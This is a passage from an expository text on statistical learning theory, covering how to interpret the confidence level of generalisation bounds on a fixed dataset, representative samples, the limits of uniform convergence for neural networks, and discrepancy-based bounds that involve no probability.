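For a loss between 0 and 1, assuming only that β is at most 2/n leaves the limit on power the same as with no stability assumption. The rigged algorithm shows how this can happen. Let τ be 50 per cent, so that the odd example turns up in half of all training sets. Dropping a given example changes the outcome only if it is the sole copy of the odd one, and with n = 50,000 the chance of that is about seven in a million. The algorithm therefore easily satisfies the assumption, although half its models are perfect and the other half are always wrong. Stability on average over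 datasets also differs from stability on the dataset in hand, which one can partly check.

Luo and Barber leave open whether some other mild assumption, on the algorithm or the data, would allow a powerful test with limited data.

The same limits apply to comparing two algorithms. The pair can be treated as a single algorithm that returns two predictions, with a loss that measures how much worse the second is than the first. Certifying that the second algorithm is better on average is then the same problem as before. The power is at most about α × 2^(N/n), which is again only about twice the error level when there is little more than one training set's worth of data. If each method is trained once on a shared training set, a benchmark with enough test examples can rank the trained models. Ranking the methods themselves requires several independent training sets or an assumption about how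 the methods behave.

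## Interpreting the stated confidence once the dataset is fixed

A 95 per cent generalisation bound fails with probability at most 5 per cent over random draws of the training set. For someone applying the bound to CIFAR-10, whose images were collected years ago, that draw has already happened. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about what such a percentage means once the data are fixed, and their arguments apply here because a generalisation bound is a kind of confidence interval. Langford (2005) places error bounds for classifiers within classical statistics because all the randomness in them comes from draws of the data.

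### A dataset that is already good or bad

*Generalization in Machine Learning via Analytical Learning Theory* (Kawaguchi, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) explains in an appendix that a training set is random only while someone is still collecting it. If the examples are i.i.d., the finished set will with high probability be good, meaning that its examples are spread in nearly the same proportions as the population distribution. I.i.d. collection is therefore an effective method. But once the dataset exists, it is no longer random. It is either good or, if the low-probability event happened, bad. Studies that use CIFAR-10, ImageNet or datasets from the public UCI repository begin with a dataset that already exists, which may be a bad one.

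This matters most when many people share a dataset. If 1,000 groups each collect their own data and apply the same uniform convergence bound at δ = 0.05, they should expect the bound to fail for at most 50 of them. If they all download one dataset instead and choose models from the same class, there is only one draw, so the inequality for the whole class either holds for every group or fails for every group.

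In the same appendix, Kawaguchi and colleagues treat a population distribution, a training set and a learned model as a single case in a large set of cases that might have occurred. The generalisation gap in the single case is a fixed number. They argue that statistical learning theory mostly describes the set, whose worst member can be very different from the single case. They grant that the set is worth studying for its own sake, but propose a theory of the single case, with bounds that do not involve probability.

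Once the dataset is fixed, the bound either holds or fails, but this does not determine how confident someone should be if they cannot tell which. A coin that has landed under someone's hand already shows heads or tails, yet most people would still put the chance of heads at one half. Statisticians disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to a computed bound.

### The 95 per cent as a property of the procedure

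Jerzy Neyman, who laid the foundations of confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that the true value has the stated probability of lying between the limits once the sample is drawn and the limits are computed. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) quotes his reply to this question: "The answer is obviously in the negative". In Neyman's account, a researcher collects data, computes two limits by a rule chosen beforehand, and states that the unknown value lies between them. A confidence level of 95 per cent is the long-run frequency with which such statements are true. In any one case, Neyman wrote in 1941, we "decide to behave as if we actually knew", and he denied that this involved any belief about the value.

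Read this way, the percentage does not depend on any judgement about which distributions are plausible, so people who disagree about that can still agree on the bound. Many generalisation bounds also hold for every population distribution, so the long run need not consist of repeated draws from one population. This makes the guarantee useful to an organisation that certifies many models. A laboratory that applies 95 per cent bounds to 1,000 separately collected datasets, some of photographs and some of medical records, should still expect no more than 50 of the bounds to fail.

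The stated confidence may be worth very little to someone with one dataset, because a valid 95 per cent bound can ignore the data altogether. For example, one could roll a twenty-sided die and, if it shows a 1, declare that the population risk is 0. On any other roll, one would declare that the risk is at most 100 per cent. The declaration is true at least 95 per cent of the time for every distribution, but anyone who sees the die knows whether it rules anything out. Morey and colleagues use a similar trivial procedure to show that the long-run frequency means nothing by itself. Neyman's theory excludes such procedures by also requiring that one prefer, among valid procedures, those that rule out false values more often.

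The stated confidence applies only if the rule for computing the bound was chosen in advance. Suppose a practitioner computes two different 95 per cent bounds from the same training set and reports the smaller. By the union bound, the reported figure may fail on up to 10 per cent of training sets. Computing each bound at 97.5 per cent restores the 95 per cent guarantee. Someone who believed each bound separately with 95 per cent confidence would see no reason to make this correction.

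### Two draws from a uniform distribution

A small example, which statisticians have used in various forms since 1939, shows how far the long-run figure can be from what we can infer from the data. If we draw two numbers independently from the uniform distribution of width 1 centred on an unknown value θ, each falls above θ with probability one half, so they fall on opposite sides of θ half the time. The interval between them is therefore a 50 per cent confidence interval for θ.

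Now look at the observed range d, the distance between the two numbers. Neither number can be more than 1/2 from θ, so their midpoint can be at most (1 − d)/2 from θ. Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, derives that, for a given d, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance. The interval covers θ when the midpoint is within d/2 of it. Dividing one distance by the other gives the coverage among samples with range d:

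coverage = d/(1 − d) if d is below 1/2, and 100 per cent if d is 1/2 or more.

| Observed range d | Share of such intervals that cover θ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% |

The range is at least 1/2 in a quarter of all samples, and those intervals always cover θ. In the other three quarters, one interval in three covers θ, so the overall coverage is the stated 50 per cent. The narrowest intervals look the most precise but are the least likely to cover θ.

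Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a lost submarine that is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch at its centre. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the crew of a support ship must use them to locate the hatch. The interval between the bubbles contains the hatch 50 per cent of the time overall, but only about 5 per cent of the time when they surface half a metre apart, and always when they surface nine metres apart. A crew member who reported 50 per cent in either case would be ignoring the distance between the bubbles.

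Almudevar replies that this discredits the careless choice of an interval but not the theory of confidence intervals. On this view, a statistician should first define the interval's purpose, which then determines a single best procedure. Suppose the crew will search the whole interval, the cost is proportional to its length, and they want to succeed half the time at the lowest average cost. The best rule is to search every possible position of the hatch if the bubbles are at least 0.29 submarine lengths apart, and otherwise not to search. The average length searched is 0.24 submarine lengths, compared with 0.33 for the interval between the bubbles.

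The rule's long-run success rate is still exactly 50 per cent, even though the crew always know beforehand whether they will find the submarine. Almudevar finds the solution surprising but defends it as the right answer to a precisely stated aim. That aim, however, concerns a long series of rescues, whereas a crew whose bubbles are 0.1 apart has a single submarine to find, and under the optimal procedure they would not search for it.

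### The 95 per cent as a degree of belief

Ronald Fisher, Neyman's opponent, wanted a probability that applied to the case in hand, and he saw that this required a condition. Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, finds that condition in Fisher's discussion of Student's t, the standard method for the mean of a normal distribution. Fisher wrote that the stated probability applies because "there is no possibility of recognizing any subset of cases" for which a different value should hold. Such a subset is now called a **recognisable subset** or relevant subset.

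The covered coin meets the condition because nothing visible distinguishes hands that hide heads from hands that hide tails. A training set meets it if its owner knows that one possible dataset in twenty is bad, and knows nothing about this one that is more common among bad datasets than among good ones. The owner can then reasonably be 5 per cent confident that it is bad. People often reason this way about settled facts, as when a buyer takes the defect rate of a production line as the chance that an unopened box contains a faulty part. Kawaguchi and colleagues are right that the dataset is already good or bad, just as the part is already faulty or sound, but knowing this does not give the owner or the buyer a better estimate.

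In the two-draw example the condition fails, because samples with d below 1/2 are recognisable and have coverage of only one third. In *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, Buehler (1959) developed objective criteria for such failures, which G. K. Robinson later generalised in terms of bets. In Casella's version, a subset of samples counts against a procedure if coverage within it is below the stated confidence by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true parameter. Someone who bet at even odds that the interval between the two draws misses θ, but only when d was below 1/2, would win two bets in three for every value of θ.

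According to Zabell (1992), Fisher believed in 1956 that recognisable subsets at last justified moving from a probability about the data to a probability about the parameter, but his argument depended on the intuition that the t interval has no such subsets. Buehler and Feddersen found one in 1963. The counterexample is mild, since on that subset the interval covers the truth more often than stated. Robinson proved in 1976 that the t interval has no subset on which coverage falls short of the stated level by a fixed amount.

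Nobody has a general rule for which subset to use. Any dataset belongs to many subsets, such as the datasets of its size, those with the same balance of labels, and those on which the same network reaches zero training error. If one conditions on every detail, the subset shrinks to the dataset itself, where the failure rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, as in the appendix by Kawaguchi and colleagues. Debabrata Basu constructed a case in which Fisher's preferred kind of conditioning leads to an absurd subset.

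The two-draw example is also unusually convenient, because the coverage at a given d is the same for every θ. In a generalisation bound the unknown is the whole distribution P, and the failure rate among datasets with a given property usually changes with P. In the earlier invented case, a PAC-Bayesian bound came out at 22.4 points on a tenth of all datasets and failed on 40 per cent of those. Under a different P, the bound might hold on every dataset with that value. The bound therefore satisfies Buehler's criterion, which is violated only if the shortfall appears for every P. But the criterion does not provide a confidence level for a computed value of 22.4. Getting one requires deciding how plausible the different distributions are.

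### Averaging over distributions instead of datasets

Arthur Bowley made the same complaint when Neyman first presented his theory in 1934, wondering whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Bowley said that after seeing the data, we know only that either the value lies within the limits or something improbable has happened. To weigh these explanations against each other, he said, we need to judge how likely the possible values were before we saw the data.

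Bayesian statistics supplies that judgement explicitly. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible population distributions P. (A PAC-Bayesian bound, by contrast, holds whether or not anyone believes its prior.) Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior weight of each P by the probability that P would produce the observed dataset, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The result is the posterior, which gives the probability that the trained model's risk exceeds any given level.

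The two approaches therefore average over different things:

- a high-probability bound limits Pr(gap > ε | P), which averages over datasets and must be at most δ for every P;
- a Bayesian computes Pr(gap > ε | S), which averages over distributions and concerns only the dataset S.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert compared the frameworks by writing them in one notation, the usual Bayesian one with a single random variable added. This notation makes it easy to see that a small value of the first probability does not by itself make the second one small. For learning theory, Wolpert (1996) concludes in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that a low training error, a small Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and a large training set do not together imply that the error on inputs outside the training set is low with high probability.

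A 95 per cent limit on a classifier's error can be almost certainly wrong for a particular dataset. Suppose, as an extreme prior, that every way of labelling an enormous set of inputs yes or no is equally likely. Someone writes down a classifier, tests it on 100 inputs, and finds no errors. The labels of the other inputs are independent of those 100, so the expected error on them is still 50 per cent, yet the standard 95 per cent upper limit for such a result is about 3 per cent. The theorem behind the limit is still valid, because it allows the limit to fail up to 5 per cent of the time, and under practically every labelling a perfect score on 100 inputs has a probability of only about one in 2¹⁰⁰. Under those labellings, the limit is wrong whenever a perfect score occurs.

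Few people believe that all labellings are equally likely, since that would mean examples teach us nothing about new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object to the picture behind Wolpert's theorems, in which an algorithm works from data alone and must have some hidden bias that needs defending. They say that many standard algorithms also take a model class as input, which the user chooses for each application. Learning theory can then justify the algorithm relative to that choice, but the user still has to argue that the class suits the problem.

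The Bayesian reading gives a probability conditional on the observed dataset, which is what the dataset's owner wants to know. It also avoids the problem that worried Fisher. Casella reports results by Donald Pierce and by Robinson that if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1, there is no subset of samples on which an opponent could bet against the stated probabilities and come out ahead for every parameter value. However, a proper prior does not in general preserve the long-run guarantee, so someone who chose a bad prior can have coherent beliefs and still be wrong most of the time.

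A flat prior, which spreads its weight evenly, does not avoid the need for judgement either. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals* (2014), a comment on the paper of the same name by Morey and colleagues, discusses a study whose 95 per cent interval for an odds ratio (a measure of how strongly two things are associated) ran from 1.1 to 8.2. Under a flat prior, the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. Gelman objects that real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2, so the flat prior gives too much weight to implausibly large values. Choosing a prior is harder still for a generalisation bound, because the prior must cover distributions over, say, all labelled photographs.

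Sometimes one procedure satisfies both Bayesians and frequentists. In the two-draw example, a flat prior on θ makes θ equally likely to be anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of the midpoint. The central half of that region is then a 50 per cent interval, and for every value of d it covers θ in exactly half of the samples with that d. Casella recommends looking for such procedures, requiring first that they behave sensibly given the observed data, and then that they meet the long-run guarantee as far as possible.

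### Zero errors in a hundred trials

Even where both schools produce nearly the same number, they use it to answer different questions. Suppose a classifier fixed in advance makes no errors on 100 independent test examples. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

The frequentist limit is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors in 100 examples falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives 2.95 per cent. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality would give 12.2 per cent, because its margin does not shrink when the observed error is zero. A Bayesian with a uniform prior, which treats all error rates as equally likely beforehand, finds that the posterior probability of an error rate above x is (1 − x)¹⁰¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives 2.92 per cent. The two limits are close because the uniform prior has the same effect here as one more success, which only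 raises the exponent from 100 to 101.

Any classifier with an error rate above 2.95 per cent would complete fewer than 5 per cent of such tests without an error. The 2.92 per cent figure concerns the proportion of classifiers rather than of tests. If classifiers' error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, 95 per cent of those with a perfect score would have an error rate below 2.92 per cent.

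The frequentist confidence and the Bayesian probability can differ when the population of classifiers changes. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 classifiers, of which 99,000 have an error rate of 5 per cent and 1,000 have an error rate of 0.1 per cent. About 586 of the first group and 905 of the second will score perfectly on 100 examples. The frequentist limit for each perfect scorer is 2.95 per cent, which is wrong for the 586 from the first group, or 39 per cent of the perfect scorers. The guarantee still holds, because the limits are wrong in less than 4 per cent of all 100,000 tests, including those where the classifier made errors. A Bayesian who knew the proportions of good and poor classifiers would give a perfect scorer a 39 per cent chance of being a poor one. A Bayesian who didn't know them and used the uniform prior would be as badly misled as the frequentist.

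Like Hoeffding's inequality, neither limit applies to a model's score on its own training set.

### How evidence about the dataset moves the confidence

The owner of a dataset often knows more about it than that it was drawn i.i.d. If a check tends to give different results on datasets where the guarantee holds and datasets where it fails, its result places the dataset in a recognisable subset, and the probability of failure within that subset differs from the stated 5 per cent.

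Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of possible datasets are bad, and that a check flags 80 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. Of 1,000 datasets, 50 are bad and 950 are good. The check flags 40 bad and 95 good datasets, so about 30 per cent of the flagged datasets are bad. It passes 10 bad and 855 good datasets, so about 1.2 per cent of those that pass are bad. Both figures are compatible with the same theorem and the same δ.

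All three schools can accept this arithmetic. For a follower of Neyman, the 30 per cent is still a long-run frequency, now among flagged datasets. Someone who reads the confidence as a degree of belief should move to 30 per cent, because the flag marks out a recognisable subset. A Bayesian would do the same calculation using Bayes' rule. They disagree about the inputs, because how often a check flags bad datasets generally depends on the unknown P. A frequentist needs rates that hold for every plausible P, while a Bayesian needs a prior over P to average the rates.

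The starting figure of 5 per cent may also be too high, because δ is only an upper limit on the share of bad datasets. If the true share were 0.1 per cent, a flag from the same check would raise the probability that the dataset is bad to 0.8 per cent, not 30. Starting from 5 per cent therefore gives an upper limit on that probability, provided the check's rates are right.

The check must also be chosen before anyone sees its result. Suppose the owner runs twenty independent checks with these rates and reports one that the dataset passed. A bad dataset passes at least one of them with probability 98.8 per cent, and a good dataset almost always does, so the reported pass lowers the probability that the dataset is bad only from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent.

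## Defining a good dataset for a class of models

The class-wide bounds in the first section hold on any dataset that is good for every model in the class at once. Textbooks call such a dataset ε-representative.

### Representative samples

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a training set S **ε-representative** for a class of models H if every model h in H satisfies

|Rₛ(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε.

The definition contains no probability. Any particular S either satisfies it or does not, depending on the class, the population distribution P and the loss function.

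On an ε-representative sample, picking the model with the lowest training error is nearly as good as picking the best model in the class. Let ĥ be a model in H with the lowest training error on S, and let h* be a model in H with the lowest population risk. Then:

1. R(ĥ) ≤ Rₛ(ĥ) + ε, because S is ε-representative.
2. Rₛ(ĥ) ≤ Rₛ(h*), because no model in H has a lower training error than ĥ.
3. Rₛ(h*) ≤ R(h*) + ε, again because S is ε-representative.

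Together these give R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

Uniform convergence means that most datasets are ε-representative. For the class of a million models in the first section, at least 95 per cent of training sets of 50,000 examples are ε-representative with ε = 1.32 percentage points. For any of these sets, the model with the lowest training error has a population risk within 2.64 points of the lowest in the class.

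The proof uses a weaker condition than the definition. Step 1 fails only if ĥ has a training error far below its population risk, and step 3 fails only if h* has a training error far above its population risk. A dataset that gives some other model a training error far above its population risk violates the definition but doesn't affect the proof.

### One dataset, two classes

Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 8, all equally likely, and the correct label is "yes" for 1 to 4 and "no" for 5 to 8. The training set S contains the inputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 with their correct labels. The class consists of nine threshold rules, which answer "yes" up to some number t between 0 and 8 and "no" above it. The rule with t = 3 is wrong only on input 4, so its training error is 25 per cent and its population risk is 12.5 per cent. For all nine rules the two errors differ by at most 12.5 points, so S is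 ε-representative with ε = 12.5 points. The rule with t = 4 has the lowest training error and is always right.

Suppose the class also contains a tenth rule that is right on 2, 4, 5 and 7 and wrong on 1, 3, 6 and 8. Its training error is 0 and its population risk is 50 per cent, so the smallest possible ε rises to 50 points, although S and P are unchanged. An algorithm that uses only training error cannot distinguish this rule from the perfect one. If the class contains all 256 ways of labelling the eight inputs, 16 of them fit S exactly, and their population risks range from 0 to 50 per cent.

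Changing the distribution has a similar effect. If input 1 makes up half the population and the other seven inputs share the rest equally, the smallest ε for the nine threshold rules rises from 12.5 to 28.6 points.

Neural networks can fit even random labels, so hardly any dataset is representative for the class of all functions a large network could compute. Theorists therefore tried to restrict the class to the models that training produces on natural data. Many of the resulting bounds depend on the size of the trained weights.

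### Shrinking the class as far as it will go

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can grow with the training set even as the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell roughly as n to the power −0.43, while two well-known weight-based bounds grew at least as fast as n to the power 0.68. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell, but more slowly than the test error.

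They then asked whether a better choice of class could always solve the problem. Let G be any collection of datasets, called the typical datasets, whose total probability is at least 1 − δ. The class contains only the models that the algorithm returns on datasets in G, and ε is the smallest value for which every dataset in G is ε-representative for that class. Because G can be chosen with full knowledge of P and of the algorithm, no uniform bound on the learned models can be tighter than the ε given by the best G.

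The example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. A few coordinates carry the signal, which is 2u for label +1 and −2u for label −1, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The remaining D coordinates hold noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise vector is about 32. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of this score.

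Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1, which pushes the score of every example towards its correct label. The weights then equal the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Each example adds 2u to the signal weights, so they total 2nu. The signal therefore contributes 2n × 2 × (1/n) = 4 to the score in favour of the right label on any input.

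The noise weights are a sum of n noise vectors. On a new input, they add a random number to the score, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000 that is about 1, so the noise outweighs the signal on only about four new inputs in 100,000. A training input's own noise vector is part of the weights, and its dot product with itself adds its squared length, 32, to the score.

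Finally, let S′ be the training set S with the sign of the noise reversed in every input and the signals and labels unchanged. The 32 points that helped the classifier on S hurt it on S′.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Score for the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4: right |
| Example from S | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36: right |
| Example from S′ | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28: wrong |

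The classifier has a population risk of about 0.004 per cent, yet it misclassifies every example in S′. S′ is still an ordinary dataset. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, which is symmetric, so reversing the noise in a random training set produces another random training set with the same distribution. Nobody could tell from S and S′ alone which was sampled and which was made by reversing the noise.

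Because of this symmetry, no choice of G gives a useful bound. With δ = 5 per cent, each of four events has a probability of at most 5 per cent: S lies outside G, S′ lies outside G, the classifier trained on S has more than a tiny population risk, or that classifier gets anything in S′ right. For at least 80 per cent of training sets, none of these happens. The trained classifier then belongs to the pruned class, S′ belongs to G, and the classifier's error on S′ is 100 per cent although its population risk is near zero. The smallest ε is therefore almost 100 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous.

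S and S′ have the same distribution, so the conclusion also applies to ordinary draws. At least 80 per cent of training sets are not representative for the pruned class, in each case because of the model trained on that set's mirror image. Yet nearly all of these training sets produce an excellent classifier.

In the picture of coloured ovals from the first section, every classifier has a tiny oval of datasets that give a misleading estimate of its error. The ovals lie in different places, and together they cover almost the whole circle. We can discard only one set of bad datasets with probability δ, not a separate set for each model. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to bounds that vary by model, such as those that grow with the length of the model's weight vector. In their example this length grows as √n, which cancels the usual division by √n, so collecting more data does not improve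 the bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a real neural network. The inputs were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell the spheres apart. It had 100,000 hidden units and was trained on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points. To build S′, they moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The test error fell as the training set grew, but the network got all of S′ wrong at every size. Plots of its decisions showed that the boundary between the classes bulges around each training point, far enough to include the nearby point on the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have many such tiny distortions, though this remains unproven for natural images.

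### What is left of the definition

The 2ε argument is still correct. The construction shows that its condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and that pruning the class cannot always close this gap. Someone who found out that their dataset was not representative for the pruned class would learn almost nothing about their own model, because in this example nearly everyone with a good model has such a dataset.

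A good classifier has a very high training error on S′, whereas the danger in practice is a bad classifier with a low training error. We could weaken the definition to require only that R(h) − Rₛ(h) ≤ ε for every model in the class. In the linear example, this holds on every dataset once we drop the rare models with a high population risk, because the remaining models have R(h) ≤ ε and training error cannot be negative. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds of this kind. They add that existing proof techniques bound the gap in both directions, and they show that this includes the main ways of turning PAC-Bayesian bounds into bounds for a single network. The one-sided condition is also less useful than it looks, because the easy way to verify it here requires already knowing that every learned model has a low population risk, which the bound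 was supposed to establish.

### Objections and replies

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) accepts that the class of learned models can fail in this way but argues that uniform convergence can still bound part of the gap. The paper replaces the learned model with a **surrogate**, a similar model that depends less on the training data. The learned model's gap then splits into three parts: the difference in population risk between the learned model and the surrogate, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference in training error between the two. Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the surrogate's gap.

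They illustrate this with a finite version of the construction. Inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and a fixed rule labels them. The learned model follows the rule everywhere except on the opposites of its training inputs, with every 0 and 1 swapped. With strings of 40 bits and 1,000 training examples, the model is wrong on at most one string in a billion. But the opposites of its training inputs form an equally typical dataset, and the model is almost certain to be wrong on all of them.

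The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and replaces them with random bits each time it makes a prediction. On average, its population risk equals the original model's, but apart from rare coincidences, it errs on the opposite of a training input only if the random bits match the discarded ones. Discarding 20 of the 40 bits makes the chance of a match about one in a million, and the formula of Negrea and colleagues then limits the original model's average gap to 0.7 percentage points. Discarding only 10 bits makes the result vacuous.

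This is a guarantee about the average over datasets, and it depends on finding a surrogate that suits the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered something similar for their linear classifier. Deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but they object that this would not fully explain why the original one generalises. The two papers agree on the theorem but differ on whether a proof that uses uniform convergence for a surrogate, and other arguments for the rest, still counts as an explanation by uniform convergence.

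Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, raised a different objection by tracing the failure on the spheres to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final score. Using exact formulas for infinitely wide networks, they proved that the accuracy on S′ can take only three values, which are 0, 50 and 100 per cent if the spheres are equally common. In their experiments the accuracy jumped from one value to the next as the training set grew, and a larger output bias brought it to 100 per cent with no extra data. A network with layers of 1,000 units behaved the same way. They conclude that the problem comes from data in which only the distance from the centre matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets.

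Nagarajan and Kolter had already noticed that the effect is fragile, since the network classified S′ perfectly when the outer sphere had radius 2. They suggested, without proof, that the boundary might still be too intricate for bounds that must hold for many distributions at once. The objection weakens the spheres as evidence about realistic networks, but it does not affect the linear classifier, for which the failure is proved.

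The linear case is not isolated. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies classifiers that separate the training examples by the widest possible margin and finds two thresholds, a lower one for generalisation and a higher one for uniform convergence. Between them, the classifier generalises although uniform convergence fails, and the paper proves this generalisation with a different kind of margin bound. Nagarajan's dissertation suggests that future work could either modify uniform convergence or replace it.

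### A set of problems and one problem

Nagarajan and Kolter's tightest bound already fixes the distribution and the algorithm, but it fails because it still has to cover a whole collection of datasets. Someone with only one dataset doesn't need a bound that covers the others.

*Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) distinguishes all possible pairs of distribution and dataset from one particular pair, just as the previous section distinguished a set of possible cases from a single case. An experiment on CIFAR-10 uses one particular pair, even though nobody knows its distribution, because the process that produced the images determined that distribution.

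Some results look paradoxical if a claim about a whole set of problems is mistaken for a claim about one pair of distribution and training set. An upper bound has the form "if the class is simple, the gap is small", which does not rule out a small gap when the class is complex. Lower bounds and "no free lunch" theorems show that complexity or instability can lead to large gaps, but only for some bad distribution. They imply nothing about a particular problem unless its distribution is one of the bad ones.

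Suppose a model does well on the population corresponding to a dataset S. An artificial algorithm could return this model when its input is exactly S and a terrible model for any other dataset. This algorithm would be extremely unstable and its average error over datasets would be very high, but someone whose training set is S would still get an excellent model.

Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that the distribution, the dataset and the model together determine the population risk and the generalisation gap. Once these three are fixed, the model's class and the algorithm's behaviour on other data make no difference. The paper therefore poses the open problem of characterising the gap using only properties of the model and of the particular distribution and dataset.

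For squared loss they give an exact answer, which holds for any dataset however it arose. The simplest case is a model that predicts a number y by multiplying a number x by a weight w. Write E[·] for an average over the population and avg[·] for an average over the training set. Expanding the square gives

gap = w²(E[x²] − avg[x²]) − 2w(E[xy] − avg[xy]) + (E[y²] − avg[y²]).

Suppose w = 2, and the training averages of x², xy and y² are 1.00, 2.00 and 4.25, while the population averages are 1.05, 2.08 and 4.40. The training error is 0.25, the population risk is 0.28, and the formula gives a gap of 0.20 − 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.03. The formula involves no class of models and no probability of failure. Their theorem extends the same expansion to many neural networks, with sums over paths through the network in place of x. The formula explains where a gap comes from and shows that small weights help,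 but the owner of a dataset cannot evaluate it from the training set alone, because half its numbers are averages over the unknown population.

### Determined but unknown

The population risk of a given model can thus be a definite number that cannot be determined from the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to learn a function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. The training set maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit these examples, including the one most people would guess, which returns every number unchanged. Each of the 19 possible outputs for input 0 comes from exactly one nineteenth of these functions.

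One of these functions is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. It agrees with the guess on the three training inputs and nowhere else. If all inputs are equally likely, the guess has a population risk of 0 when it is the true function and 84 per cent when the cubic is, because it is then wrong on 16 of the 19 inputs. The risk is fully determined in each case, as Kawaguchi and colleagues say, but the training set is identical in both.

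Whether the dataset is representative is just as uncertain. Consider the class of 361 straight lines, the functions that multiply x by one number, add another and keep the remainder. The three examples are ε-representative for this class with ε = 28 points if the true function is the line, but ε must be at least 84 points if it is the cubic. So even someone with unlimited computing time to check every line could not tell from S whether S is good for the class.

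A high-probability bound limits how often such a coincidence can happen. If the cubic had been the true function from the start, the chance that all three random training inputs fell on the three points where it agrees with the line would have been (3/19)³, or 0.4 per cent. But for any three inputs, some cubic agrees with the line at those points, so ruling out such a cubic for this dataset takes the kind of prior judgement that Bowley asked for.

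Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot fully supply that judgement, because inferring the next problem from past problems is a learning problem with the same difficulty. They propose favouring functions that a short program can compute, given all the information already available. Kawaguchi and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from the same difficulty, accepting that it is very hard to say how well a particular model will generalise without detailed information about the problem.

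## Bounding the error on a given dataset without probability

Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) prove a bound on the generalisation gap for one distribution, one training set and one trained model, without reference to a random draw. Their approach, which they call analytical learning theory, adapts the Koksma–Hlawka inequality from numerical integration, where people estimate the average of a function from its values at a few chosen points. Training error is the same kind of estimate, with the loss as the function and the examples as the points.

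### Discrepancy and variation

The bound is the product of two numbers, one measuring how closely the dataset matches P and the other measuring how much the model's loss changes from example to example.

Suppose each example is a number t between 0 and 1. For any cut-off s, we can compare the share of training examples at or below s with the probability of that range under P. The **star discrepancy**, D*, is the largest difference over all cut-offs. If each example consists of d numbers, D* is the largest difference between the share of examples inside a box and the probability of that box, over all boxes with one corner at the origin and sides parallel to the axes.

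The **variation in the sense of Hardy and Krause**, V, is simplest for a single number t, where it is the total distance that the loss travels up and down as t goes from 0 to 1. A loss that rises steadily from 0 to 1 has V = 1, one that rises to 1 and returns to 0 has V = 2, and a constant loss has V = 0. The theorem is

|R(h) − Rₛ(h)| ≤ V × D*.

It has no confidence parameter, and it holds for every dataset, even one that somebody picked by hand to mislead.

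For example, let P be the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the correct answer for t be t itself. A model that always answers 0 has squared error t². Its population risk is the average of t², which is 1/3, and V = 1.

| Training examples | D* | Bound, V × D* | Training error | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.327 |

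No pair of examples has a discrepancy below 0.25 for this P, so 0.25 and 0.75 are the best possible pair. Both examples in the other pair are at or below 0.10, where P puts only a tenth of its probability, and the model looks almost perfect on them.

A model that always answers t + 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 for every t, so V and the bound are 0, and the gap is 0 on both datasets. Because the loss never changes, a single example is enough to measure it, however unusual that example is. Kawaguchi and colleagues connect this with one-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from one example because it already has suitable knowledge from elsewhere.

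### Where the product comes from

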